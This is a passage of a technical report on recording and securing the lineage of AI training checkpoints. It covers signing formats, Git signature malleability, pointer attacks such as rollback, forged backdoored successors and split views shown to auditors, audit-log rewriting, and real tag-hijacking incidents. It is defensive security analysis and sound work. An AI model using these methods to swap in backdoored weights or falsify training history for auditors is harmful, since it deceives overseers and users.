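Training histories often fork. If the loss jumps at step 5,300, engineers may restart from C4 with a lower learning rate. The new checkpoint at step 5,000 then has the same parent as C5. Both commits are authentic, and the pointer shows which one the team continued from.

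A fine-tuned model works the same way, except that its commit has different data and usually its own pointer. In this example, a team fine-tunes C4 to produce F1 and later averages F1 with C6 to produce M1:

```
C1 <--- C2 <--- C3 <--- C4 <--- C5 <--- C6 <--- M1
                         ^                       |
                         |                       |
                         +--------- F1 <---------+
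```

M1 has two parents, so its name is H(manifest, metadata, [C6, F1]). An edit to C3 now changes the names of F1 and M1 as well. The metadata has to list each parent's share in the average, in the same order as the parents. Lore allows at most two parents per commit, which suits source code, but averaging five checkpoints would take four merge commits, three of them for intermediate models that were never made. A format for model lineage should allow any number of parents.

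It also helps to label the relation to each parent. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that works only when added to its base model, so its commit must name the base even though its manifest does not contain it. A distilled model learns from a teacher's outputs and may contain none of the teacher's weights. If the record called both the base and the teacher "parent," an auditor looking for copied weights could mistake the teacher for their source.

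Some derivations are much easier to check than training. To verify M1, the auditor can read 28 GB of weights from each parent, repeat the average with the same number format and compare the result with M1. Sharif's draft offers a similar record for quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. The record names the full-precision model, the conversion program and its hash, and lists the error introduced in each layer. An unusually large error could indicate that somebody altered a layer during conversion. The draft has no field for the base of a fine-tuned model, although its introduction mentions fine-tuning as a stage.

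Git and Lore users can also rewrite history. A rebase replays the edits from a series of commits on top of a different parent. This is harmless for source code, but it would make a checkpoint's lineage record false, because the weights in C6 came from C5 and editing the parent field doesn't change that. Giving C6 a different parent would require training it again from that parent. Squashing replaces a series of commits with a single one. The result can still be accurate, though less informative, such as a commit for steps 1,001 to 6,000 with C1 as its parent. Lineage software should refuse rebases and keep the original commits after a squash.

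Lineage also has to continue after training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend processors, describes a five-stage chain: continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, conversion to another file format, deployment and evaluation. Each stage writes a record beside its output and a copy to a central registry, so someone who receives only the weights can still find their origin if the registry is offline. The two copies protect well against loss, but they reveal an edit only if somebody compares them, and anyone who can write to both can change both.

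### What to sign

A signature on c₆ covers everything that C6 refers to, back to C1. Signing every commit as the run writes it is still better, because the person who signs C6 may never have looked at C2. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) recommends checking signatures whenever somebody uses a model, including as the starting point for another model.

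OpenSSF also publishes the most widely backed format for this purpose, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it covers a whole set of files, such as weights, configuration and tokenizer, with one signature. The signing program works in four steps:

1. Hash each file.
2. List the file names and hashes in a statement.
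3. Sign the statement and put both in an envelope.
4. Add what a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and save the result as a separate file.

The statement follows a general format from in-toto, a project for securing software supply chains. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a list of subjects, each with a name and a hash, and a "predicate" containing the signer's claims about them. In OMS, each subject is a file path and its hash, according to PyPI's *rh model signing*, the documentation for one package of the software. The envelope format is DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope), and Sigstore calls the final file a bundle.

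Operators can sign with a plain key, a self-signed certificate, a company's own certificate system or a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, which also runs a public log of signatures. The verifier recomputes the file hashes and compares them with the signed list. Someone who needs only one version of the weights can check only those files. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025 comes with an OMS signature.

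An OMS statement has no standard field for a parent, so valid signatures on C4 and C6 don't show that one descends from the other. Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources, model version and hardware among the metadata they hope to add with CoSAI. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. The lowest is basic integrity, which OMS currently provides. The second is chained signatures and lineage, and the third is detailed provenance.

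An operator can work around this by placing the commit record in the folder with the weights before signing, so that the signature also covers the parent's name. But the standard OMS verifier treats the commit like any other file, so separate software has to follow the link to C5. The operator could instead write its own in-toto statement with c₆ as the subject and the parents in the predicate, which is cleaner but requires others to adopt the same fields.

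### One commit with two valid names

OMS keeps the signature in a separate file, whereas Git puts it inside the commit. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that, because of this, an attacker can turn a signed commit into a second one that has the same files, parents, author and message and a valid signature, but a different hash. The attacker needs neither the private key nor a weakness in the hash function.

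The attack works because Git's hash and its signature cover different bytes. The signature covers the commit without the signature itself. Git then inserts the signature and hashes the result to get the commit's name. Anyone who can rewrite the signature in another valid form therefore changes the name and nothing else. Ginesin found a method for each signature type that GitHub, the largest hosting service for Git, accepts in this way:

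| Signature type | Change to the signature | Git's local check | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | replace the number s with n − s | accepts | accepts |
| RSA and EdDSA | add a field that the signature doesn't cover | accepts | accepts |
| S/MIME | write a length in two bytes instead of one | rejects | accepts |

An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The verifier uses them to compute a point on a curve and checks only its horizontal coordinate. An attacker can replace s with n − s, where n is a public constant of the curve. This gives the mirror image of the point, which has the same horizontal coordinate, so the signature still verifies. For RSA and EdDSA, the attacker leaves the signature's numbers unchanged and adds an unsigned note to the container around them.

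GitHub marked both commits "Verified" and kept a separate permanent record under each commit's name. Git's move from SHA-1 to SHA-256 doesn't prevent this, because the two commits are different strings of bytes.

The damage is limited because the twin contains the same files, and an auditor who recorded the original name still gets the original commit. Only the newest signed commit can have a twin without breaking other signatures. If C1 to C6 were signed Git commits, an attacker could produce a twin of C6. A twin of C4 would require a new parent field in C5, which would invalidate the signatures on C5 and then C6.

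Twins cause the most trouble for records keyed by commit name. If a safety team blocks C6 by name after finding a backdoor, someone with access to a mirror can offer the same weights under the twin's name, with a valid signature. A database of evaluations would have no results for the twin, or would list it as a separate model. An auditor who finds two signed commits for step 6,000 might also falsely accuse the operator of keeping two histories, when an outsider made one of the commits.

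Ginesin proposes that verifiers convert every signature to one standard form before they trust the name. A new lineage format can avoid the problem more simply by computing the name from the unsigned fields and storing the signature elsewhere. The chain rule above does this, so rewriting a signature does not change c₆. Sharif's draft appears vulnerable because it uses ECDSA, stores the signature inside each attestation, and links to the attestation's hash without excluding the signature.

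Blocklists should use the manifest root or, better, the hashes of the individual tensors. Even these stop only unmodified copies, because anyone can change one unimportant weight and get a new hash.

### Publishing a checkpoint in the right order

The commit makes C6 available in storage, but readers who follow "main" still arrive at C5. The writer publishes the new checkpoint in five steps and waits for storage to confirm each one before going on:

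1. Write the chunks.
2. Write the manifest.
3. Write the commit and its signature.
4. Check that the parent and all the chunks are present.
5. Change "main" from C5 to C6.

The final step uses compare-and-swap, in which the writer asks the pointer store to set "main" to c₆ only if it currently contains c₅. The store compares and replaces the value as one indivisible action, so no other writer can change it in between. Lore also follows this order, and its server checks every uploaded commit before moving the pointer.

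Large runs need this because they can't save everything at the same instant. Borrill proves that if machines can fail independently, no moment exists at which a checkpoint is certain to be either entirely saved or entirely absent. If each of n machines completes its part with probability q, the chance of a mixture of new and old parts is

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

For 64 machines and q = 0.9999, this comes to 0.6 percent, or about nine of 1,400 saves. Borrill estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model has at least 4,000 separately saved parts, which would make roughly a third of saves incomplete. The value of q is an assumption. At a given q, correlated failures would reduce the share of incomplete saves, because machines that tend to fail together also tend to succeed together, though Borrill claims the opposite.

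Incomplete saves do little harm if the pointer moves last. Readers see only what "main" refers to, so a mixture of parts stays invisible until a complete set exists. A crash at any point has a definite outcome:

| When the writer crashes | What storage contains | Where "main" points |
|---|---|---|
| During chunk upload | Some chunks of C6 | C5 |
| After writing the manifest | All chunks and the manifest | C5 |
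| After writing the commit | A complete C6 | C5 |
| During the pointer change | A complete C6 | C5 or C6 |

If the crash comes during upload and the machines have lost their memory, the run has to resume from C5. If the commit exists, the restarted software can verify it and finish the last step. A crash during the pointer change may leave it unclear whether the change worked, so the writer should read "main" before doing anything else. If the change had gone through, repeating the compare-and-swap would fail because "main" would no longer contain c₅, and the software might treat that failure as a conflict even though its own change had succeeded.

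Sometimes the restarted run ignores the finished C6 and repeats steps 5,001 to 6,000. Unless training is exactly repeatable, the repeated steps produce another commit for step 6,000 with different weights. The abandoned C6 remains in storage with a valid signature and a genuine parent, and an auditor shouldn't take its presence as evidence of fraud.

Two writers can also compete, typically when a scheduler loses contact with job A, assumes it has died and starts a replacement, job B. Both train from C5 and produce different checkpoints for step 6,000. A changes "main" from C5 to its own commit. B then tries to change "main" from C5 to its own commit, but the pointer no longer contains c₅, so the store rejects the update. Without the comparison, B would overwrite A's value and A's checkpoint would silently drop out of the history.

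In Lore, the losing user downloads the other changes, merges them and tries again. The server can do this automatically when the changes don't overlap. That option should stay off for checkpoints, because combining the weights of A and B would create a third model that neither job trained. B should stop, or publish its commit under another name if somebody wants to keep it.

Compare-and-swap can miss intermediate changes, which is known as the ABA problem. If somebody moves "main" from C5 to C6 and back to C5, a delayed writer that still expects C5 will succeed. Storing a counter beside the hash and increasing it with every change prevents this, but someone who controls the store can still move the pointer back.

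### Where to keep the pointer

Lore keeps pointers in a key-value store, a database that maps names to values, which supports only read, write, compare-and-swap and list. The store can be Amazon's DynamoDB on a server or a set of locked files on a small machine. To find the newest commit on "main", Lore first looks up the branch's permanent ID and then the newest commit for that ID. Users can therefore rename a branch without affecting its history, but an attacker could tamper with either mapping. Each Lore client also has its own store and can work offline, so an auditor must check which store's "main" a commit name came from.

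Git calls its pointers refs and by default stores them as text files that contain a commit's hash. It locks a ref while changing it and can first check that the ref still holds the expected value. Git can also log every change locally, but this log is off by default in the repositories that servers normally use.

Training programs often use a cruder pointer. DeepSpeed writes the name of the newest checkpoint folder, such as "global_step6000", to a text file called "latest". Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training large models, writes the step number to a similar file. This is enough to restart a job, but somebody can replace the weights in the folder without changing the pointer, because a folder name is not a hash. Two jobs that save to the same place can also overwrite each other's value, and a crash at the wrong moment can leave an empty file. Writing the commit's hash to a temporary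 file and then renaming it over the pointer file makes replaced weights detectable and prevents a crash from leaving the pointer empty. Jobs that share a pointer still need a lock or compare-and-swap to avoid overwriting each other's updates.

BatchWeave doesn't use a changeable pointer. It manages training data, but its method would also work for checkpoints. A writer publishes new batches by creating a list with the next number in its name, such as 00000011.manifest. The writer uses a conditional put, which creates the object only if no object with that name exists. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer this. Readers find the newest list by looking for higher numbers. Writers never reuse a number, so the ABA problem doesn't arise.

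| Design | What the pointer contains | If two writers compete | Earlier values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | Commit hash | Compare-and-swap rejects one | Overwritten |
| Git refs | Commit hash | A lock and a check of the old value reject one | Sometimes in a local log |
| "latest" file | Folder name or step number | The later write wins | Overwritten |
| BatchWeave | Numbered list of batches | Conditional put rejects one | Kept until cleanup |

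A writer that loses a race in BatchWeave takes the winner's list, adds its own batches and tries the next number. Sun and colleagues estimate how often this happens with N writers, each of which waits T seconds between attempts and needs τ seconds to read the old list and write a new one:

p = 1 − e^(−(N−1)τ/(T+τ))

With 16 writers, τ = 0.2 seconds and T = 10 seconds, about a quarter of attempts would fail. τ increases as the lists grow, so BatchWeave measures it during the run and lengthens the wait to keep collisions rare.

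For checkpoints, the vulnerable period runs from when a job loads or publishes the parent until it publishes the next checkpoint. That is roughly 14 minutes for 1,000 steps on the 500 GPUs assumed earlier, rather than a fraction of a second. Two jobs that train from C5 will almost certainly conflict at the next save. The job that publishes second can't quickly add its work to the first job's, as it could with a list of batches, because its weights depend on the parent it started from. A refused pointer change is therefore a useful sign that two jobs are running where there should be one.

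For lineage, numbered objects seem the best of these designs. An operator could store c₆ in an object numbered 6 and c₇ in an object numbered 7, and keep them all, so ordinary publishing never destroys an earlier value. An administrator can still delete the highest-numbered object and make an old commit look current, so the operator still needs an independent record.

### What garbage collection deletes

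Crashes, abandoned branches and lost races leave commits that no pointer leads to. To remove them, the garbage collector starts from every pointer, follows the parent links, marks each commit, manifest and chunk it reaches, and deletes the rest. Each abandoned checkpoint of a pretraining run wastes nearly the full 112 GB, so operators have a good reason to collect often.

The pointer therefore determines which commits survive as well as which one is current. If somebody moves "main" from C6 back to C4 and no other pointer leads to C5 or C6, the next collection deletes both. This is correct behavior for the collector, but it destroys the evidence of the change. Where Git's local log exists, it delays the deletion, by default for 30 days. An operator can protect commits for longer by creating a permanent extra pointer to every commit it publishes.

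Deduplication can also leave a published checkpoint with a missing chunk. The writer skips uploading a chunk that already exists in storage, but if that chunk belongs only to an abandoned commit, the collector may delete it before the writer publishes the checkpoint. A grace period for new chunks doesn't help, because this chunk is old. The writer can instead renew a chunk's date whenever it reuses the chunk, and check that all chunks exist just before moving the pointer. The renewal has to come first, or the collector could still delete a chunk between the check and the move.

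Epic Games rejects this kind of collection for Lore, arguing that walking through every version of a very large repository takes too long and that reference counts are hard to keep correct. Lore instead labels each file's chunks with a permanent file ID and, on request, erases all chunks with that ID. Model lineages are small enough to walk through, since the chunk hashes of all 1,400 checkpoints take only 1.2 GB.

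BatchWeave deletes training data as a run progresses. After each checkpoint, every reader records the version of the batch list it had reached, and a background program may delete anything older than the lowest recorded version. The run can always resume from its latest checkpoint, but an auditor cannot replay earlier steps, such as 2,001 to 3,000, once their batches are deleted. An operator that expects an audit has to delay deletion or copy the batches elsewhere.

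Few operators will keep 157 TB of checkpoints forever, but they can keep all commits and manifests and delete most of the chunks. Keeping every tenth checkpoint in full would take 15.7 TB. The chain would still be complete back to C1, and an auditor could check any surviving checkpoint against it. Re-running the training between two deleted checkpoints would be harder, since the auditor would have to start from the last surviving one and repeat up to 10,000 steps to reach the next.

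## What an attacker can do by changing the pointer

A reader can check every chunk against its address, every commit against its name and every signature against the right public key, and still load the wrong checkpoint. All these checks start from the hash behind "main", and none tests whether that hash is correct. If an attacker changes "main" from c₆ to c₄, the reader downloads C4 and every check passes, because C4 is a genuine, signed checkpoint.

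Git has the same weakness. Developers can sign commits and tags, but a branch is only a name and a hash, and Git doesn't sign the link between them.

### How researchers attacked Git

*On omitting commits and committing omissions* (Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues, USENIX Security 2016) describes what an attacker can do with that link. The attacker can change the shared repository but has no developer's signing key. Someone who has broken into the server can edit the branch file directly. Someone on the network can redirect a developer to a fake server for a while. A malicious developer can change a branch in their own copy and let Git's normal synchronization carry the change to the server.

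The team's attacks worked on a standard Git server, GitHub, GitLab and other popular hosting services. In a rollback, the attacker points a branch to an older commit, so a security fix disappears. In what the team calls a teleport, the attacker points a branch to a commit from another branch, such as untested experimental code. Deleting a branch or tag hides it from everyone who doesn't already have a copy. Tags, which mark releases, are just as vulnerable. If an attacker makes the tag for release 1.1 lead to the signed tag for release 1.0, Git's verification command reports success.

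One experiment carried out a complete teleport. The team set up two Linux machines, one as a developer's computer and the other as a fake GitHub server. The repository had an experimental branch in which one line of code appeared twice by mistake, the kind of error that some researchers suspect caused a serious flaw in Apple's software. On the fake server, the team changed one hash so that the main branch pointed to the experimental commit. When the developer fetched the latest changes, Git merged the faulty line into the developer's work, and the developer signed the result. The attacker could then stop redirecting traffic, and the developer's next upload would put the faulty line into the real repository under the developer's valid signature.

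The researchers had installed a certificate on the developer's machine to make it trust the fake server. The experiment therefore shows what happens after a successful interception, but not how easy interception is. An attacker who can write to the pointer store doesn't need to intercept anything.

Git already had a partial defence called push certificates, in which a developer signs each change to a branch. Torres-Arias and colleagues found them inadequate because a dishonest server can withhold a certificate or replay an old one along with the old history. They proposed a signed log of pointer changes instead and tested it on GitHub's five most popular repositories. It added between 0.009 and 6.5 percent to their size and about two seconds to each upload. The paper's conclusion gives the storage overhead as under 1 percent, which is true of four of the five. These overheads would be negligible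 for a training run. At about 325 bytes per entry, 1,400 pointer changes would take up 455 KB.

### Six attacks on the example run

Suppose "main" points to C6 and a second pointer, "chat", points to F1, the model fine-tuned from C4. The operator has signed every commit, and readers check all hashes and signatures. In the table, "Pointer store" means the attacker can change pointers and nothing else.

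| Attack | Access needed | Checks that still pass | Effect on resumed training or release | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback: "main" moves from C6 to C4 | Pointer store | Chunks, manifest, signature, ancestry | The run repeats steps 4,001 to 6,000; a release brings back faults fixed since C4 | A saved copy of c₆; leftover commits C5 and C6; training logs beyond step 4,000 |
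| Substitution: "main" moves to F1 | Pointer store | Chunks, manifest, signature, ancestry | Pretraining continues from the wrong model; an untested variant reaches users | F1's training data and settings; C6 missing from its ancestors |
| Forged successor: "main" moves to C5′, built on C4 | Pointer store and chunk store, plus a signing key if readers check signatures properly | Chunks, manifest, ancestry, and the signature if the attacker has the key | Training builds on the attacker's weights; a release may contain a backdoor | A second pretraining commit for step 5,000 beside C5; no training job that matches C5′; records of key use |
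| Freeze: readers never learn of C7 | Pointer store, a mirror or the reader's connection | Everything, including a check that the pointer only moves forward | A restarted job repeats work; users keep a faulty model | The age of the newest commit; the name c₇ from another source |
| Split view: the auditor and the cluster see different heads | Control over what each reader receives; also the chunk store and signing key if one history is false | Everything, for each reader separately | The auditor approves a history that the cluster doesn't follow | A comparison of the two heads |
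| Deletion: "main" disappears | Pointer store; the garbage collector does the rest | Everything that the remaining pointers lead to | A restart fails or begins from an older checkpoint; a released model loses its record | Outside copies of pointer names and hashes; deletion logs; backups |

Much of this evidence is useful only if the attacker can't change it. A pointer store may keep its own log, but its administrator can often edit both the log and the pointers. In *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*, Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues point out that attackers who take over a service such as GitHub can drop or reorder entries in its activity log. Access rules also offer limited protection, since one privileged user can switch a rule off, make a forbidden change and switch the rule back on.

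### Rollback and substitution

Whether a rollback succeeds depends on when it happens, because a running job keeps its state in GPU memory and needs to read "main" only when it starts. If somebody moves the pointer to C4 while the job is training towards step 7,000, the job's next compare-and-swap fails, because "main" no longer contains c₆. On the 500 GPUs assumed earlier, this would happen within about 14 minutes. The failure helps only if the software raises an alarm. A program that instead reads the new value and retries would put C7 in place and hide the attack.

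An attacker can avoid this by waiting until the job has stopped. When the job restarts, it loads C4, every check passes, and training continues. Repeating 2,000 steps takes about 28 minutes, or 233 GPU-hours. Going back 100 commits would mean repeating nearly a day of training.

The new job then publishes another commit for step 5,000, with C4 as its parent and a genuine signature. This looks exactly like an ordinary restart after a jump in the loss. The operator can tell the two apart if the job scheduler records the last completed step independently of the pointer store and somebody has to give a reason for restarting from an earlier step.

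A rollback can do more damage to a release. A script that follows "main" would ship C4 with every fault the team has since corrected, and any evaluation filed under "main" would describe a different model from the one shipped.

Substituting F1 may fail on its own, because a fine-tuned model is often saved without an optimizer state that suits pretraining. A checkpoint from an abandoned branch of the same run is a more convincing substitute, because it has the same tensor names and shapes, the same file format and a plausible step number. It may also contain the learning rate that led the engineers to abandon that branch.

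Torres-Arias and colleagues considered writing the branch name into each Git commit as a defence, but rejected the idea. Attaching a new branch to an old commit would then change the hash of that commit and all its descendants. Including the name also wouldn't stop a rollback, because the older commit carries the right branch name. A checkpoint's commit can easily include the identity of the training run, since that never changes. This would expose F1 under "main" to a reader who knows which run "main" should follow, but C4 would still pass.

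### What a reader's memory can catch

A reader who remembers the last commit they accepted can refuse any new one that doesn't descend from it. Courtès (2022) describes this check in GNU Guix, which distributes software through a Git repository. Guix stores the commit from which the user last updated. If the server offers a commit that is neither the stored one nor a descendant of it, the update stops with an error unless the user explicitly allows a downgrade.

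On the example run, the result depends on what the reader saw last:

| Where "main" appears to point | Reader who last saw C6 | Reader who last saw C4 | New reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (rollback) | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| F1 (substitution) | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| C5′ on C4, validly signed | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| C6, although C7 exists (freeze) | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
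| A history rewritten from C3 onwards | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

Courtès acknowledges a gap in the middle column. If a development branch starts from the main branch, moving the main pointer to it counts as forward movement. He thinks the developers would soon notice, which makes the attack less attractive. In the example, even a reader who has seen C6 would accept M1, the average of C6 and F1, because C6 is one of its parents. Descending from the last good checkpoint is therefore a weaker condition than being the next checkpoint of the run. A training job can apply the stricter condition by also checking the run's identity and the expected step.

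New readers have no earlier commit to compare with. Guix's installer includes a starting commit and the fingerprint of the key that signed it. An operator could similarly print a recent commit's name in a contract or on a model card. A new reader who received c₅ this way would refuse C4 but would still accept C5 after the team had published C6.

A reader's record of the last accepted commit also has to survive a restart. Training jobs often start on fresh machines, so a job that keeps this record only on its local disk becomes a new reader each time. Saving the commit's name in the pointer store would not help, because an attacker who can change the pointer there could change the saved name too.

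The check also blocks deliberate rollbacks. When engineers go back to C4 after a failed stretch of training, every reader who has seen C6 will refuse the change until somebody overrides the check. Courtès reports that the check was most noticeable to advanced users who switched to development branches. An engineer who sees the warning every week will soon stop reading it, so an operator should probably require a second person to approve each override.

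### A forged successor

To create C5′, the attacker has to upload new chunks, a manifest and a commit before moving the pointer. The attacker lists C4 as the parent, copies plausible settings from C5 and fills the manifest with their own weights. This is the model swap that Banerjee and Aarne worry about, with a false lineage added.

The attacker also needs the operator's key only if readers check whose key made the signature. If readers check only hashes, the attacker needs no key, and if they accept any valid signature, the attacker can sign with their own key. Courtès points out that a signature doesn't help readers who can't tell whether the signer had permission. Guix therefore keeps a list of permitted keys inside the repository and accepts a commit only if it is signed with a key listed in every parent commit. Adding or removing a key takes an ordinary signed commit.

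Under the same rule, a revoked key can still sign children of older commits that list it. Suppose the list in C4 includes an engineer's key, and the team removes the key in C5 after a theft. The thief can't extend C6, but can still sign a child of C4, because C4's list hasn't changed. A new reader would accept that child, though a reader who has already seen C5 would refuse it. Dates don't help much, since the thief can write any date into the commit. After revoking a key, the operator should give new readers a starting point later than the revocation.

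An attacker with a current key could build on C6 instead. The false commit would then look like the expected next checkpoint, and remembering c₆ would not help anyone detect it. If the attacker has both stores and a valid key, the operator can't distinguish the forgery from their own work using the lineage record alone, and has to compare the commit with the scheduler's job records, the logged loss, and the signing service's list of requests.

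If a job resumes from C5′, its later checkpoints also contain the effects of the poisoned weights, but they carry genuine signatures from the training system. Once the team discovers the forgery, it can use the parent links to find every later checkpoint and fine-tuned model that descends from C5′. Without those links, the operator might have to treat every model made since the break-in as suspect.

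### Freezes and split views

An attacker can freeze a pointer without forging a value, by continuing to serve an old one. A reader who asks for "main" gets c₆, which was correct an hour ago. Torres (2016) quotes a similar case from a discussion on Git's mailing list. A repository has had three signed states, A, B and C, where B has a bug and C fixes it. If a user has A, an attacker can offer B and withhold C. The user sees a normal update, and the chain of signatures doesn't show that C exists.

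If the attacker freezes the actual value in the pointer store, the training job will detect it. When the job publishes C7, the store reports success but leaves the pointer at c₆, so the job's next compare-and-swap, from c₇ to c₈, fails. A freeze works better against readers who use a mirror, or when the store returns different values to the writer and the readers. Guix warns users when they update from a mirror, but Courtès writes that Guix can't tell whether a commit is the latest on its branch.

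The signed-log system gittuf leaves freezes out of its threat model. Yelgundhalli and colleagues argue that developers would notice a freeze because they communicate in many other ways. This seems reasonable for a team of programmers who discuss their changes every day. It is much less convincing for an automatic release script or a customer's server, which reads the pointer without any such communication.

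During an active run, readers can detect a stale pointer from the commit schedule. If new commits normally arrive every 14 minutes, a pointer that hasn't moved for three hours needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove tampering, because a paused run looks the same. A finished model has no schedule. It might receive one correction in six months, and a customer who never hears of it has no reason to suspect that the pointer is out of date.

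A freeze can also waste effort. Torres-Arias and colleagues describe an attacker who hides one developer's work until a second developer has repeated it. The attacker then reveals the first version, and the second developer merges the two. In the example run, hiding C6 from a replacement job makes the job repeat steps 5,001 to 6,000. The operator loses 14 minutes of computing and has to investigate a conflict that looks like an ordinary race between two jobs.

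To show two readers different histories for a long time, an attacker must control the software that answers them or one reader's connection. A short split view is easier because it requires only write access to the pointer store. The attacker moves "main" to another commit while the auditor is downloading, then moves it back. A running job won't detect the change if the attacker restores the true value before the job's next save. Torres-Arias and colleagues emphasise such temporary attacks because they leave no trace in the repository.

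The operator has the strongest reason to present a split view to an auditor. If it used a forbidden dataset from step 4,001 onwards, it could change one pointer to show the auditor C4 and claim that the run stopped there. If the auditor already knows that the run reached step 6,000, the operator can rewrite C5 and C6 with false data fields. This takes two new records of a few hundred bytes each, because the false commits can refer to the genuine chunks. The auditor would then download the real weights with a false account of their training.

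The two readers can discover the deception by comparing the 64-character names of their heads over a channel the attacker doesn't control. Torres-Arias and colleagues regard permanent splits between groups of developers as too obvious to worry about, since people would soon notice that fixes weren't arriving. But an auditor and a training cluster normally aren't in regular contact like this. The auditor may visit only once, and a machine that reads "main" at startup wouldn't ordinarily report what it found. Independent witnesses can make the comparison routine.

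Earlier research offers a weaker guarantee that doesn't need a separate channel. SUNDR, a network file system from 2004, has users sign statements about the state of all files and exchange them through the untrusted server. If the server shows two groups different histories, it must hide each group's later updates from the other, because a group would detect the fork as soon as it saw one. This is hard to keep up when users work together for months, but easy when an auditor downloads one history and never returns.

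### Deletion and lost evidence

If somebody deletes the "main" pointer, the next job that tries to load it gets an error. This makes deletion the easiest attack to notice at first, though poorly written software can hide it. A training program that can't find a checkpoint may start again from random weights or load the next pointer it recognises.

The garbage collector does the lasting damage, so the attacker doesn't need permission to delete chunks. With "main" gone, "chat" still leads to F1 and then through C4 back to C1. The collector keeps these five commits and deletes C5 and C6, along with their 224 GB of checkpoints. Every remaining commit verifies, and an auditor who only follows "chat" finds a complete and consistent history.

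Rolling back to C4 or moving "main" to F1 has the same result. An attacker could therefore leave the pointer in the wrong place and let somebody discover the problem only after the next collection. By then, the operator can't simply move "main" back.

Permanent extra pointers protect against accidents, but an attacker who can delete "main" can usually delete them too. A safer design has the collector also read a list of protected commits that the pointer store's administrators can't edit. It is also easy to set the collector not to run if a pointer has disappeared or moved backwards since the last collection, and to have it keep all commit records, which take up very little space.

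If the chunks are gone, an outside copy of c₆ proves only that a commit with that name existed. If the commit record also survives, it shows the parent, the training inputs and the manifest's root. The record can't restore the weights, but an auditor could use it to recognise a backup of them.

### Why an unanchored chain can be rewritten

Pointer attacks substitute one authentic history for another or attach a false commit. The operator can also rebuild the whole chain, and a published audit log for language models shows how little this takes. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, present a small open-source library that records events such as the start of fine-tuning, a saved checkpoint or a manager's approval. It appends each event to a text file and links it to the previous one:

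h_i = H(event_i, h_(i−1)), with h_0 = "GENESIS"

H is SHA-256, and "GENESIS" is a fixed word that anyone can read in the program. To verify the log, the library starts from this word, recomputes every hash and reports the position of the first mismatch.

Suppose the log has six events and the third names a forbidden dataset. The operator can change the dataset's name and recompute h₃ through h₆, just as an insider could recompute the commit names after editing C3. The verifier starts from the same word, finds six matching hashes and reports success, because it compares the file only with itself.

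Removing the end is even easier, because the operator doesn't have to recompute anything. Deleting events 5 and 6 leaves the first four unchanged. Replaying the chain can detect careless edits in the middle, but the chain alone can't reveal a missing end or a complete rewrite. It therefore doesn't fully support the claim by Ojewale and colleagues that auditors can replay it to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log.

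In the paper's broader design, each writer can sign its own events, and the operator can anchor the log in an outside timestamping or transparency service. Both measures would strengthen protection, but they are optional, and the prototype as described includes neither. Signatures would stop a storage administrator who doesn't have the keys, but not an operator who controls all of them.

The verifier needs a hash from somewhere else. An auditor who wrote down h₄ can detect any later change to the first four events, including their deletion. The operator can still rewrite events 5 and 6, because h₄ doesn't depend on them. The time between outside copies therefore determines how much history the operator can rewrite. With one copy a day and a commit every 14 minutes, this would be about 100 commits. An outside copy can't correct an event that was false when the operator first recorded it.

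### When attackers moved real version tags

In March 2025 attackers changed the version tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a small program that software projects run automatically on GitHub to list changed files. A project could refer to a version of the program by its tag instead of its commit hash. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30066 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, the attackers made the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 point to one malicious commit. Projects that referred to the program by one of these tags then ran the malicious code, even if they had used the same version for years.

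According to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the attacker disguised the commit as the work of renovate[bot], a legitimate program that proposes updates. The attacker added it to a genuine proposal by that bot, which the project's software merged automatically, and then overwrote the existing tags. Researchers at the company StepSecurity detected the attack on 14 March. More than 23,000 repositories were affected, according to the project's security advisory, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

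The malicious code read passwords and keys from the build machine's memory and printed them in the build log, which anyone could read if the project's logs were public. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, lists cloud access keys, GitHub tokens and private RSA keys among the secrets that may have been exposed. It adds that an earlier compromise of another GitHub program, reviewdog/action-setup, may have made the attack possible.

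This combines a forged commit with moved pointers. The old commits stayed intact, so a project that named the program by its full commit hash would have kept running the old code. Such a project also misses genuine fixes until somebody updates the hash. The same distinction led to a correction of the 2016 study by Torres-Arias and colleagues. The study said that Git submodules, which include one project inside another, automatically follow a tag or branch. USENIX's *Errata Slip 2* limits the weakness to users who add an option that makes submodules do so.

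A similar attack followed in March 2026 on Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Fluid Attacks' *Use of software with malware In github.com/aquasecurity/trivy* says that an attacker with stolen credentials moved 76 of 77 version tags in one Trivy repository and all seven in another. Openwall (2026) gave the count for the first repository as 75 of 76. Three days later, malicious versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 appeared on Docker Hub, a service that distributes ready-to-run software. GitHub had no release or tag for either version, so anyone who compared the two services could see that something was wrong.

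Neither incident involved training checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne warn of model swaps, but their real-world example is a different kind of attack. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek R1 learned from it during training. That attack corrupted the training data but did not change the checkpoints' names or pointers.

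The tag attacks still matter to anyone who trains models. An operator whose build system ran the malicious code may have exposed the credentials for its pointer store, and perhaps its signing key, which would make all six attacks possible. Commits can also contain names whose targets can change. If C6 describes its training program as "trainer, version 2" and its data as "latest", its hash protects those words but not what they refer to. Somebody can replace the program that the tag points to without changing c₆, and an auditor who later follows the name will examine code that the run never used. Every reference inside a commit should therefore be a hash, with the readable name beside it.

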